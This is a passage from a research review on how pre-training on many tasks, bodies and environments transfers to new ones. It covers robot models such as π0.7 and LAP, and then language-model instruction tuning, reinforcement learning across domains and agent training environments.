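Robot trials are easy to bias because a person sets up the scene and judges the result. The Toyota testers did not know which policy they were running. They placed the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera view, then ran every policy once from that arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next. Each policy got 50 real attempts per task and condition, or 200 in simulation. Even with 50 attempts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and with 10 attempts by about 31. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

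Five of the real-world tasks were long and absent from pre-training. To slice an apple, for example, the robot had to core it, unsheathe a knife, cut the apple into halves and then slices, wipe the knife and put it away. The fine-tuned model did better than the baseline on the five tasks overall. Its success rate was clearly higher on only two of them, but it completed clearly more steps on four.

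The single-task policy never finished setting the breakfast table. The pre-trained model did better after fine-tuning on only 15% of the demonstrations, but a baseline that never succeeds is easy to beat. Results on five new simulated tasks give a better estimate of how much data pre-training saves. On those tasks, the fine-tuned model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a baseline trained on all of them. If the full set held 100 demonstrations, the effective data transferred would be more than 70.

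Pre-training helped more when conditions changed. Under familiar conditions, the fine-tuned model clearly beat the baseline on three of 16 simulated tasks from the pre-training set. That rose to ten when the lighting, textures and camera positions were new.

The benefit depended on fine-tuning, however. Without it, the pre-trained model did no better overall than the single-task policies, even on tasks it had been trained on. In eight comparisons on real robots, it was clearly worse in three, and the other five showed no clear difference. The team suspects that the model's small language network did not reliably make it do the requested task.

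Fine-tuning sometimes hurt performance. When turning a cup upside down in simulation, the fine-tuned model succeeded 33.5% of the time, well below both the baseline and the same model before fine-tuning. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. The fine-tuned model also did worse than the baseline at stacking plates when conditions changed, and the team could not find a systematic cause. On the long new tasks, it succeeded more often than the baseline, but its success rates were still mostly low.

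Some details of the training could have shifted the comparison in either direction. After the trials, the team found that it had scaled some pre-training data with values meant for another source. A smaller check in simulation suggests that this error made the pre-trained model perform worse, mainly under changed conditions. However, the team trained the baseline at the fine-tuning learning rate, which was one fifteenth of the pre-training rate. The baseline did train for longer, but better tuning might still narrow the gap, as it did in the permutation experiment. The margins of error also leave out differences between training runs.

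### More tasks or more demonstrations

To test how much the breadth of pre-training mattered, the Toyota team pre-trained models on 25%, 50% and 100% of its own tasks, and on all of them plus the public data. It then fine-tuned each model on the five new simulated tasks. Because success rates were too low to distinguish the models, the team compared the average share of steps completed over 1,000 attempts per model.

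With 15% of the target demonstrations, performance clearly improved with each increase in pre-training data, with no sudden jump. Adding the public data no longer made a clear difference when all the target demonstrations were used. This fits the usual pattern in which pre-training matters less as target data grows. But each cut to the pre-training data removed demonstrations along with tasks, so we can't tell from this test which of the two mattered.

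A larger study in simulated kitchens has the same problem but includes a helpful comparison. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, pre-trained a robot model on 50 or 300 household tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each. The model, GR00T N1.5, had already trained on other robot data. They then fine-tuned it on tasks in kitchens it had not seen. Some of these target tasks were in both pre-training sets, while 16 multi-step tasks were in neither. The table gives success rates on multi-step tasks after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of each:

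| Pre-training in simulated kitchens | Tasks in both pre-training sets | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| 50 tasks | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| 300 tasks | 28.7% | 32.3% |
| 300 tasks plus generated demonstrations | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Going from 50 to 300 training tasks added 2.5 points on tasks the model had already trained on and 8.5 points on new ones. If the extra demonstrations had helped only by providing more training overall, the two gains should have been more similar. The wider range of tasks probably mattered, though some of the 250 additional tasks may also have closely resembled the new ones.

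After pre-training on 300 tasks, the model reached 32.3% on the new tasks with 50 demonstrations of each. Without this pre-training, it needed 500 demonstrations to reach 33.3%. Averaged over all the target tasks, and with the generated demonstrations included, pre-training cut the target data needed to about a third, close to the Toyota estimate.

With no data from the new multi-step tasks, the same pre-trained model succeeded in only 0.2% of its attempts at them. It had learned skills that made the tasks easier to learn, but it couldn't yet combine those skills on its own.

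Training a model on new tasks can make it lose earlier skills. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained a model first on 65 single-skill tasks and then on 20 longer ones, its success rate on the first group fell from 41.5% to 13.9%. In Banyan, by contrast, the agents with the most varied training improved on earlier tasks as they learned later ones.

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates task count from data volume most clearly, although its model doesn't control a robot. The model estimates from a video of a task how many seconds remain until the task is complete. Developers can use these estimates as rewards when a robot practises. The training set contained 1.67 million recordings of robots, simulated robots and people.

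The team shrank this set either by removing a share of each task's recordings or by removing some tasks entirely and keeping every recording of the rest. At each size, from 1% to 75% of the full set, the two versions had about the same number of recordings. The team then measured the error on tasks that were in none of the training sets.

With every task included, adding recordings beyond a small fraction of the total barely reduced the error. Adding tasks, however, kept reducing it well past the halfway point. A developer who can collect only a fixed number of recordings would therefore do better to spread them over many tasks, at least for this kind of model. New tasks also bring new objects and scenes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of varied goals. And the measure is prediction error, which was an unreliable guide to success in earlier robot experiments.

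A test on real robots also held the amount of data fixed. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Physical Intelligence's generalist robot model π0.5. The researchers trained one version without the most task-diverse 20% of the robot data and another without a random 20%. The version without the most diverse data did significantly worse on short tasks for which the company had collected no demonstrations, while the version without a random 20% still did well.

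Both versions had the same amount of data, so volume can't explain the difference, but relevance could. The most diverse fifth of the data is also the part most likely to contain something close to an unusual test task, and removing a single closely related task was enough to ruin small networks' performance on the predecessor task.

### Why quality labels help with mixed data

More data sometimes made the kitchen robot worse. Nasiriany and colleagues used a program to turn human demonstrations of 60 single-skill tasks into 1,615 hours of generated ones. Adding these to the human demonstrations of 300 tasks lowered success on new multi-step tasks from 32.3% to 22.7%, slightly below the result with 50 tasks. The researchers found that the generated demonstrations varied in quality. Adding them also shifted the data towards single-skill tasks, which may have contributed to the drop.

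Ai and colleagues avoid some of this harm by labelling each recording with how well the robot did the task. The labels give a quality score from 1 to 5, the length of the attempt, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of the attempt. The model receives these labels along with the instruction.

To see why this helps, consider a robot looking at a crumpled shirt. Ordinary imitation learns the mixture of actions that people took in that situation:

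p(action | scene) = Σ_q p(q | scene) · p(action | scene, q)

If half the demonstrations are careful and half are sloppy, a policy that imitates them accurately will be sloppy half the time. A model that also receives a label q for the quality of each demonstration learns p(action | scene, q), so it can distinguish careful folding from sloppy folding. When the robot is working, its operators request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast attempt. The poor demonstrations are still useful because they show a wider range of situations, including ones that a careful person rarely gets into.

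The team tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. It ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set, with and without labels. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse without labels, but with them the model kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell.

Labels also let the company train π0.7 on recordings of its earlier models performing tasks, including their failures. Some of those models had each specialised in one task through reinforcement learning. Without task-specific fine-tuning, π0.7 matched these specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. This shows that one model can learn many specialists' skills, but it isn't evidence of transfer to new tasks, because these tasks were in the training data.

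### The air fryer and what counts as new

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. Its best-known new task is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company collected no demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot did not finish the task when told only to load the sweet potato, though it completed part of it after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

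After several such sessions, the team used the person's instructions to train a second policy to issue the steps. The robot then worked alone about as well as it had with a human coach. Nobody had to steer the arms through the task. But the person had supplied the order of the steps, so the coached attempts test whether the robot can follow unfamiliar short instructions, not whether it can work out how to use an air fryer.

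There is also a dispute over how unfamiliar those steps were. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, and recordings of a different robot arm in DROID, a public dataset. The company says these recordings look quite different from its own test and concludes that the model combined several skills.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes that loading a sweet potato into an air fryer was a new task for the model. In the video from the DROID dataset, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is very close to the same task. The article compares this overlap to test questions leaking into a language model's training data.

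Ai and colleagues accept that they can't say for certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data, and that it may be "remixing" skills from other situations. They say this is what compositional generalisation means. They also argue that it makes little difference to users whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of known parts, since nobody has to collect data for the task in either case.

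The reply is convincing about usefulness, but we still can't tell which new tasks the robot will be able to do. If π0.7 can combine distant skills, it should be able to operate many appliances that appear nowhere in its data, but if it needs a recording of nearly the same action, its success will depend on which recordings the data happens to include. Retraining the model without the air fryer recordings would help show which is true.

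Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence that the model can do more than repeat a familiar action. In one task, the robot had to take food out of a microwave and put it in a fridge. The training data included robots doing the reverse, but the company had collected no data for this task. In the other, the robot had to put rubbish in a tub and dishes in a bin, when the data always showed the opposite. A robot that copied the most similar recording would fail both tasks. π0.7 did far better on both than the company's earlier models.

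On the fridge task, the robot needed a second model that generated images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. That model had learned from web images and videos as well as robot data, so some of the ability to reverse the task came from outside the robot recordings.

### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar arm

The same command moves a longer arm further, and a grasp that works for one gripper may fail for another. Ai and colleagues tested how π0.7 handles such differences with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The company had collected most of its folding data on much smaller and lighter arms, and had no laundry data for the UR5e.

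π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e with an 80% success rate and completed 85.6% of the task on average. For comparison, the team asked ten expert operators to control the same arms remotely. They had an average of 375 hours' experience across various robots, but none had folded a shirt with this one. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task.

The robot also changed its technique rather than just replaying the recorded movements. People folding with the small arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 gripped from directly above on the UR5e, which suits the larger arms better. The comparison with people shows that the result is good, but not how much pre-training contributed. Measuring that would require testing how many UR5e folding demonstrations a model needs without the other robots' data.

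In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They tested publicly released robot models, including π0.5, on three single-arm robots absent from the training data, and every released model scored zero.

For most of these models, the zero is weak evidence about transfer, because they also failed on a robot that was in the training data. The exception is a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the DROID dataset, which worked well on the DROID robot but failed on all three new ones. One of the new robots had the same type of arm as the DROID robot, but a different gripper and a different arrangement of wrist cameras.

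Zha and colleagues suspected that the way developers teach actions to these models was partly to blame. Most robot models start from a network pre-trained on images and text, then learn to output codes for movements that mean nothing in ordinary language. Learning these codes may damage the general knowledge that would transfer to another robot. Their alternative has two parts:

1. A program converts each recorded movement into a sentence, such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt forward 30 degrees". The image-and-text network learns to predict this sentence.
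2. A smaller network uses the first one's internal features to produce the actual motor commands. Its training doesn't alter the first network.

The resulting model, LAP-3B, succeeded in just over half of its attempts on the three new robots. A model with the same design and data, but with conventional action codes instead of descriptions in words, succeeded about half as often. That model still scored well above zero, so the training data or other parts of the method must explain some of the gap between LAP-3B and the released models. The team ran 20 attempts at each of two tasks per robot, which is enough to establish a difference this large when the results are combined, but not to rank the robots.

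Robots with different bodies therefore need more than the common interface that He and Xu call for. Several of the released models represented actions as gripper movements, which mean the same thing on every arm, but still failed. Ai and colleagues likewise found that using gripper movements instead of joint angles did not noticeably improve transfer in their earlier models.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because only Zha and colleagues tested robots whose response to commands appeared nowhere in the training data. π0.7 had trained on the UR5e for other tasks, such as putting a bag in a backpack, although Physical Intelligence says the UR5e was one of the robots with the least data. The model could therefore learn from those tasks how the arms respond to commands, and from the small robots how to fold a shirt, so only the combination of robot and task was new. Similarly,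 transformers in the regression experiments could combine directions they had trained on but failed along new ones.

Transfer to a new body also varied by model. When Ai and colleagues moved tasks from the UR5e to a small two-armed robot, π0.5 did very poorly, while its successors π0.6 and π0.7 both did well. On a harder move, from the small two-armed robot to a single UR5e arm, π0.7 was clearly the best of the three. So π0.5's failure in the tests by Zha and colleagues doesn't mean that π0.7 would fail. Larger and more varied data, pictures of the next goal, and more informative labels could all have contributed to the improvement.

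Running π0.7 on a robot absent from its training data would show how much its success depends on earlier data from the arms. Retraining it without any UR5e recordings would be a more controlled test. Until then, the shirt result is strong evidence that a skill can transfer to a robot with some recordings in the training data, but much weaker evidence for transfer to any new robot.

Transfer to a new body can also be useful when the model needs some demonstrations on that body. On a robot that was new to all the models, the comparison models needed about 2.5 times as many demonstrations as LAP-3B to learn to hang a roll of tape on a rack. The tasks were fairly simple, and Zha and colleagues have not tested two-armed robots or high-precision tasks.

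### Learning from video of human hands

Humans are an unusual source of skills to transfer to robots because people already perform far more tasks than any team could demonstrate with robots. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes. Software estimated how each person's wrists and fingers moved and converted this into movements of a robot hand with 22 joints. The model learned to predict these movements from the images and a description of the task.

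The team pre-trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video and fine-tuned each on robot demonstrations of tasks such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps. The average share of each task completed rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting hand movements in new human videos fell along the curve

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but the squared error would then be negative beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, with the error falling from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the curve can't continue indefinitely.

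The experiment varied the hours of video but didn't vary the number of tasks while holding hours fixed, so it doesn't show whether 6,000 tasks are better than 600 tasks each filmed for ten times as long. Huang and colleagues did make that kind of comparison for RynnValue, and about a fifth of their recordings were first-person human video, but they didn't test how much the human video contributed. Together, the two studies make a good case for collecting human video of many different tasks, though neither directly tested human video and task variety in combination.

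Zheng and colleagues first trained a model on a large collection of human video. To link that video to the robot, they added a middle stage of training on 344 tabletop tasks, with about 50 hours of human demonstrations and 4 hours of robot demonstrations recorded from matching camera positions. They then taught the model to fold a shirt using a single robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones, and it scored 0.88. Models that skipped either the large human collection or the middle stage failed.

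This required less generalization than learning from one example, because the model also saw 100 people's attempts at the task, and the middle stage had included other kinds of folding. But it shows that human demonstrations can replace most of the robot demonstrations once a model has learned how human and robot bodies correspond. The EgoVerse robot trials also suggested this.

The middle stage mattered less when there were more robot demonstrations. With 20 to 100 demonstrations per task, pre-training on human video alone gave much better results than no pre-training, and adding the middle stage improved them further. For a humanoid robot with shorter arms and three-fingered hands, the team included some of that robot's own data in the middle stage, and human pre-training then raised success by more than 30 points on both test tasks. These trials were small, with two training runs and usually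 ten attempts for each, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact scores.

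## Language models trained on many domains and environments

Most text tasks are easy to write down, and a program can check the answers to many of them. Language model developers can therefore assemble thousands of training tasks, while robot developers struggle to record a few hundred. But language model developers add these tasks after the model has learned to predict a vast amount of text. If the model then does well at something new, the ability may come from the added tasks or from the original text. Much of the research below tries to determine which.

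### Instruction tuning

The first large experiments fine-tuned models on existing datasets rewritten as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task. To test their model, FLAN, on one kind, they removed every dataset of that kind from its training. For example, a model tested on whether one sentence implies another might have been trained on translation and summarisation, but never on implication. With both models tested zero-shot, FLAN (137 billion parameters) beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Scores on held-out tasks were still rising when the team had added all the kinds of task it had, but the same training lowered those scores in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

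Multitask training can also help smaller models generalize to new kinds of task. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, on datasets that each had several differently worded prompts, and held out four kinds of task for testing. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

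Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) raised the number of tasks to 1,836 in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. Their largest model, with 540 billion parameters, gained 9.4 points on average on held-out tests, but most of the benefit of adding tasks came from the first 282. The tasks were also less varied than their number suggests, because they came from 473 datasets in 146 categories.

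The team offered two explanations for the flattening. The later tasks may have added little that was new, or the training may mainly have taught the model to express knowledge it already had. The second is plausible because fine-tuning used only about 0.2% as much computation as pre-training. Unlike in the regression experiments, nobody can calculate what an ideal learner would do with these tasks, so the flattening alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

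### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Many studies since 2025 have used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the most common method, GRPO, the model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight. The program gives each solution a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes a solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

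advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, all their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Three studies trained models on one domain at a time and tested them on others. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 problems per domain and a base model (one trained to predict text, without instruction tuning) with 4 billion parameters. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used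 3,000 problems in each of six domains and base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for base models.

| Tested on | Trained on the same domain | Trained on another domain | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | Logic +24.2, science +20.8, puzzles +18.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Science | +27.3 | Puzzles +18.5, logic +13.4, maths +9.0 | Yang and colleagues |
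| Logic | +76.6 | Puzzles +12.8, maths +9.0, science +3.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| Puzzles | +26.7 | Maths +3.8, logic +3.4, science +2.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Maths | +19.6 | Logic +12.0, code −5.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Logic | +76.4 | Maths +8.9, code −4.0 | Li and colleagues |
| Code | +6.5 | Competition maths −6.9, number game −37.9 | Li and colleagues |
| Maths, code, science | Gains | Clear gains, mostly on easier tests | Cheng and colleagues |
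| Logic, simulation, tables | Gains | Little or no gain | Cheng and colleagues |

Both logic rows use knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Maths training added about 9 points in both studies, and training on the puzzles themselves added about 76. In the simulation domain, the model has to predict a program's output without running the program.

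The effect on coding scores depends on the test. After training on competition maths, the base model's score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on the HumanEval programming test but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on another, MBPP. Training on a number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, lowered both scores. The instruction-tuned model lost less, an average of 7.1 points after the maths training and 2.3 after the number game. Li and colleagues also found that scores drop sharply when the prompt format in testing differs from the one in training, so some of the losses may come from wrongly formatted answers.

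Answer format can raise scores as well as lower them. The science test in the table, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%. The 4-billion-parameter model started at about 10%, and maths training raised it to only 19.6%. A model that scores below chance is often failing to give a usable answer, and learning to give one would raise its score even if it learned no science. Similarly, code training raised the 7-billion-parameter base model from 0.3% to 31.2% on logic-grid puzzles, but the instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% before any such training. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by training until accuracy levelled off and by checking the pattern in a larger model that follows instructions better. Their finding that some domains gain from training on other domains and others don't is therefore more reliable than any single number above.

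Training on harder problems also narrowed the benefit. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on difficult maths instead of a mix, its score on a hard maths competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### Bringing out what pre-training contained

Training on logic puzzles improves maths, but training on maths does little for logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both attribute this to what the models saw in pre-training. The models had seen a lot of maths, so almost any practice in careful reasoning brings out that knowledge, but they had seen few logic puzzles and had to learn how to solve them from the puzzles themselves.

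This fits the table, but neither team measured how much of each domain the pre-training data contained. Cheng and colleagues did test the idea in another way, by comparing models before and after training when each had many attempts at a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. If the untrained model matches the trained one given enough attempts, training has made correct solutions more frequent but has not made new problems solvable.

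With 64 attempts, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one on competition maths but not on logic-grid puzzles, so training seems to have added an ability for the puzzles. The trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead over the untrained version in both domains. Training that brings out existing knowledge is therefore a good explanation for much of the transfer to maths, but reinforcement learning can also teach something new when the training set includes the right tasks.

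*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis that suggests when such training should help on a new problem and when it should harm. In this analysis, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training changes how likely the model is to pick each strategy, and the change carries over to a new problem to the extent that it shares features with the training problems. Whether the model gets better at the new problem depends on which strategies training made more likely, which ones work on that problem, and which ones the model tended to pick before training. If training suppresses every strategy that works on the new problem, the model loses its ability to solve it. The proof assumes that the training problems share no features with one another, but real problems do.

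### Strategies that collapse on harder problems

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) built an artificial task that let them see which strategy a model used. The model receives the code of a function that changes strings of digits, along with an output, and has to find two different inputs that produce that output. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 3 could come from 3 or 8. The model can work backwards through the function to derive the answer, or it can guess whole strings and check them.

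Deriving an answer is far more efficient than guessing it. If only one of the million six-digit strings is correct, working out its first digit leaves 100,000 possibilities, while rejecting one guess leaves 999,999. Pang and Wang prove that, on average, reinforcement learning rewards each step by how much it raises the chance of a correct answer, even though the program checks only the final answer. Training should therefore favour derivation.

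A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 18 functions did well only on problems similar to those in its training. On six new functions with outputs of the same length, it was about 90% accurate and used derivation 85% of the time. On problems with longer outputs, it used derivation less than half the time and often guessed until it ran out of space. On functions whose output differs in length from the input, its accuracy was 6%.

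Replacing half of the training problems with ones that have a single correct input nearly doubled the use of derivation on the hard tests and greatly improved accuracy. This is surprising because the tests ask for several inputs, which makes the new problems less like the tests than the ones they replaced. The new problems helped because they rewarded the right strategy more clearly. Further experiments indicated that greater variety and greater difficulty were not the main cause. The new problems were still related to the tests, since they also involved inverting a function on strings.

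More single-answer problems did not always help. With three single-answer problems for every multiple-answer one, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with an equal mix. It chose the right method and then made mistakes, for example in arithmetic with remainders. It had also practiced finding several answers less.

Pang and Wang suggest that in ordinary maths, too, strategies carry over but reliable execution needs practice in the domain. Across six maths tests, the average score was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on multiple-answer problems alone, and 39.8% after the equal mix. The model trained without the mix did slightly better on the easiest test, and the solutions Pang and Wang read suggested that it was more reliable at long calculations. This evidence is thin because two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so the mixed model's 10% on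 one of them means three correct answers. The collapse on unfamiliar strings is better supported, and it shows that strategies can also fail to transfer.

### Several domains in one model

If each domain needs its own training, a developer can train a model on all of them, either together or one after another. Yang and colleagues found that the order can matter a lot. In an evaluation separate from the one in the table, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on science. Training it on maths afterwards lowered its score to 25.4%, but training on maths first and then science gave 40.8%.

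A model trained on logic, then maths, then science scored 87.3% on logic and 36.7% on science. With the order reversed, it scored 63.8% and 27.0%. Mixing all three domains gave 95.4% and 40.0%, better than training on logic or science alone, and the maths score was only about two points lower than with maths-only training. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of six domains did as well as or better than training on the target domain alone. The mixture contained the same 3,000 target problems plus 15,000 from other domains, so the other domains did little harm, but the extra training may explain some of the gains.

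### Agents in five environments

Maths problems and logic puzzles are different tasks in much the same environment, since the model reads text and writes an answer in both. An online shop and a house to explore are different environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of practice under one set of rules, even on many tasks, can replace practice under many sets of rules. It proposes counting two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart by what it sees and what its actions do.

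Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested how far training carries over between environments. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each in all five:

- **WebShop:** find and buy a product that fits a description, by searching and clicking.
- **SearchQA:** answer questions with the help of a search engine.
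- **TextCraft:** make items from ingredients in a text version of Minecraft.
- **ALFWorld:** do household tasks, such as heating food, through text commands.
- **BabyAI:** move around a grid of rooms and handle objects.

The table shows scores out of 100 for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the training environment in bold. The last two columns give the average change in the other four environments for each model size.

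| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Change elsewhere (7B) | Change elsewhere (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 | +6.3 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 | −0.7 |
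| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 | +1.4 |

Training in one environment raised scores in that environment by 15 to 65 points for the larger model and by 18 to 79 points for the smaller one. In other environments, the average gains were 3.4 and 3.3 points, respectively. Scores fell in 12 of the 40 pairs of training and test environments. Each test had only 90 to 400 tasks, so changes of a few points in a single pair are uncertain, but the difference between gains in the training environment and gains in other environments is far too large to be noise.

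New tasks in a familiar environment were much easier. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The change of environment was therefore a bigger obstacle than the change of task, which supports the distinction Zhang and colleagues draw.

The target environment mattered more than the amount of training data. All four kinds of outside training raised the larger model's BabyAI score, by 10.6 points on average. Outside training left the SearchQA score unchanged on average and lowered the ALFWorld score slightly. Xi and colleagues point out that ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which does little to help an agent correct itself. TextCraft had the fewest training tasks, 444, yet training on it transferred best in the larger model.

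Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's score on WebShop, a related environment, by 18.5 points, but training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points. On WebShop, the untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the important details.

In the worst case, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on BabyAI's lists of available actions and chose actions badly without them. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, which this explanation doesn't account for. The scores average eight attempts at each task, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

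### A second training environment

The team then trained the larger model in a second environment after the first, in all 20 possible orders. In 15 of the 20 cases, its final score in the second environment was lower than after training there alone, and the average across all 20 was 2.3 points lower. The largest drop was in BabyAI, where the model scored 75.6 after ALFWorld training and 88.8 without it. Earlier training in one other environment therefore did not generally raise the final score, though it may still have reduced the practice needed early on. The team concludes more favourably that training in sequence preserves old skills and generally matches or improves on training in the second environment alone.

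Forgetting was mostly mild. The first environment's score fell by about 2 points on average, but TextCraft lost 9.3 points after training on SearchQA.

Training in a second environment also added little general skill. Averaged over all the training orders, models trained in two environments scored 3.8 points above the untrained model in the three environments they had not trained in, compared with 3.4 points after one environment. Training on BabyAI still lowered WebShop scores. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. The order also mattered, as training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order.

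When the team trained in all five environments, one after another or mixed, the results were similar, with some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. One model can therefore learn five environments, but training in all of them left no sixth for testing transfer. The study doesn't show whether training in 50 or 500 environments would help where training in two did not.

### Synthetic environments

Few research groups can build hundreds of environments by hand, so several now have language models write them. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generated 191 environments for about a dollar each. Each environment is a working program with its own database, rules and tools (19 on average) for tasks such as managing orders or messages. Other generated programs check whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent can earn reward however it reaches the goal.

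The team first trained models to imitate a larger model's successful behaviour in 140 of the environments, then used reinforcement learning in the other 51. It tested them on three existing sets of tool-use tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.9 to 41.9 on the first set, from 38.2 to 44.8 on the second and from 60.0 to 72.5 on the third. Some of this improvement could come from copying a stronger model, but with reinforcement learning alone the same model still reached 37.6 on the first set. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained that way gained only 2.4 points on the same set.

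Scores rose fastest over the first 20 environments and kept rising after that, with no clear limit. Adding environments also added demonstrations, so part of the rise may come from having more data.

The similarity of the training environments to the test made surprisingly little difference. Song and colleagues ranked the environments by how closely their descriptions matched the first test, then trained one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both clearly beat the untrained model and differed only slightly from each other. This counts against the idea that the gains came from a few environments that happened to match the test. However, the ranking compared descriptions of topics and tools, and all the environments, including the test, have the same structure, in which an agent calls tools that read or change stored data. An agent trained on hospital bookings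 may do well with airline bookings because the two tasks are nearly the same.

One part of the test supports this reading. Some tasks lack a tool that the agent needs, so the agent has to notice that the tool is missing and ask for it. The training data had no such cases, and imitation training did not improve the 8-billion-parameter model on them.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes existing environments instead of creating new ones. A layer of software can alter the starting state, restrict what the agent sees or does, or join two tasks, while the original program still checks the result. For example, if an agent always finds the mug on a table, the software can hide it in a drawer. A language model reads the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness and designs a change to target it.

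The largest reported gain, 9.0 points on unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task, came from giving the agent written advice, without training the model's weights. The agent scored 70.4% with advice drawn from practice in environments with targeted changes, compared with 61.4% with advice from the original environments. With reinforcement learning on a different model, the altered environments raised success on familiar task types from 81.4% to 87.9% but did not improve success on unfamiliar types, which went from 89.6% to 88.8%. Both tests took place in the same household world, so neither measures transfer to a new environment.

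### Changing the software around the model

An agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, manages its memory and organises its steps. The same model may be used in different companies' harnesses. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether varying the harness during training makes a model less dependent on any one harness.

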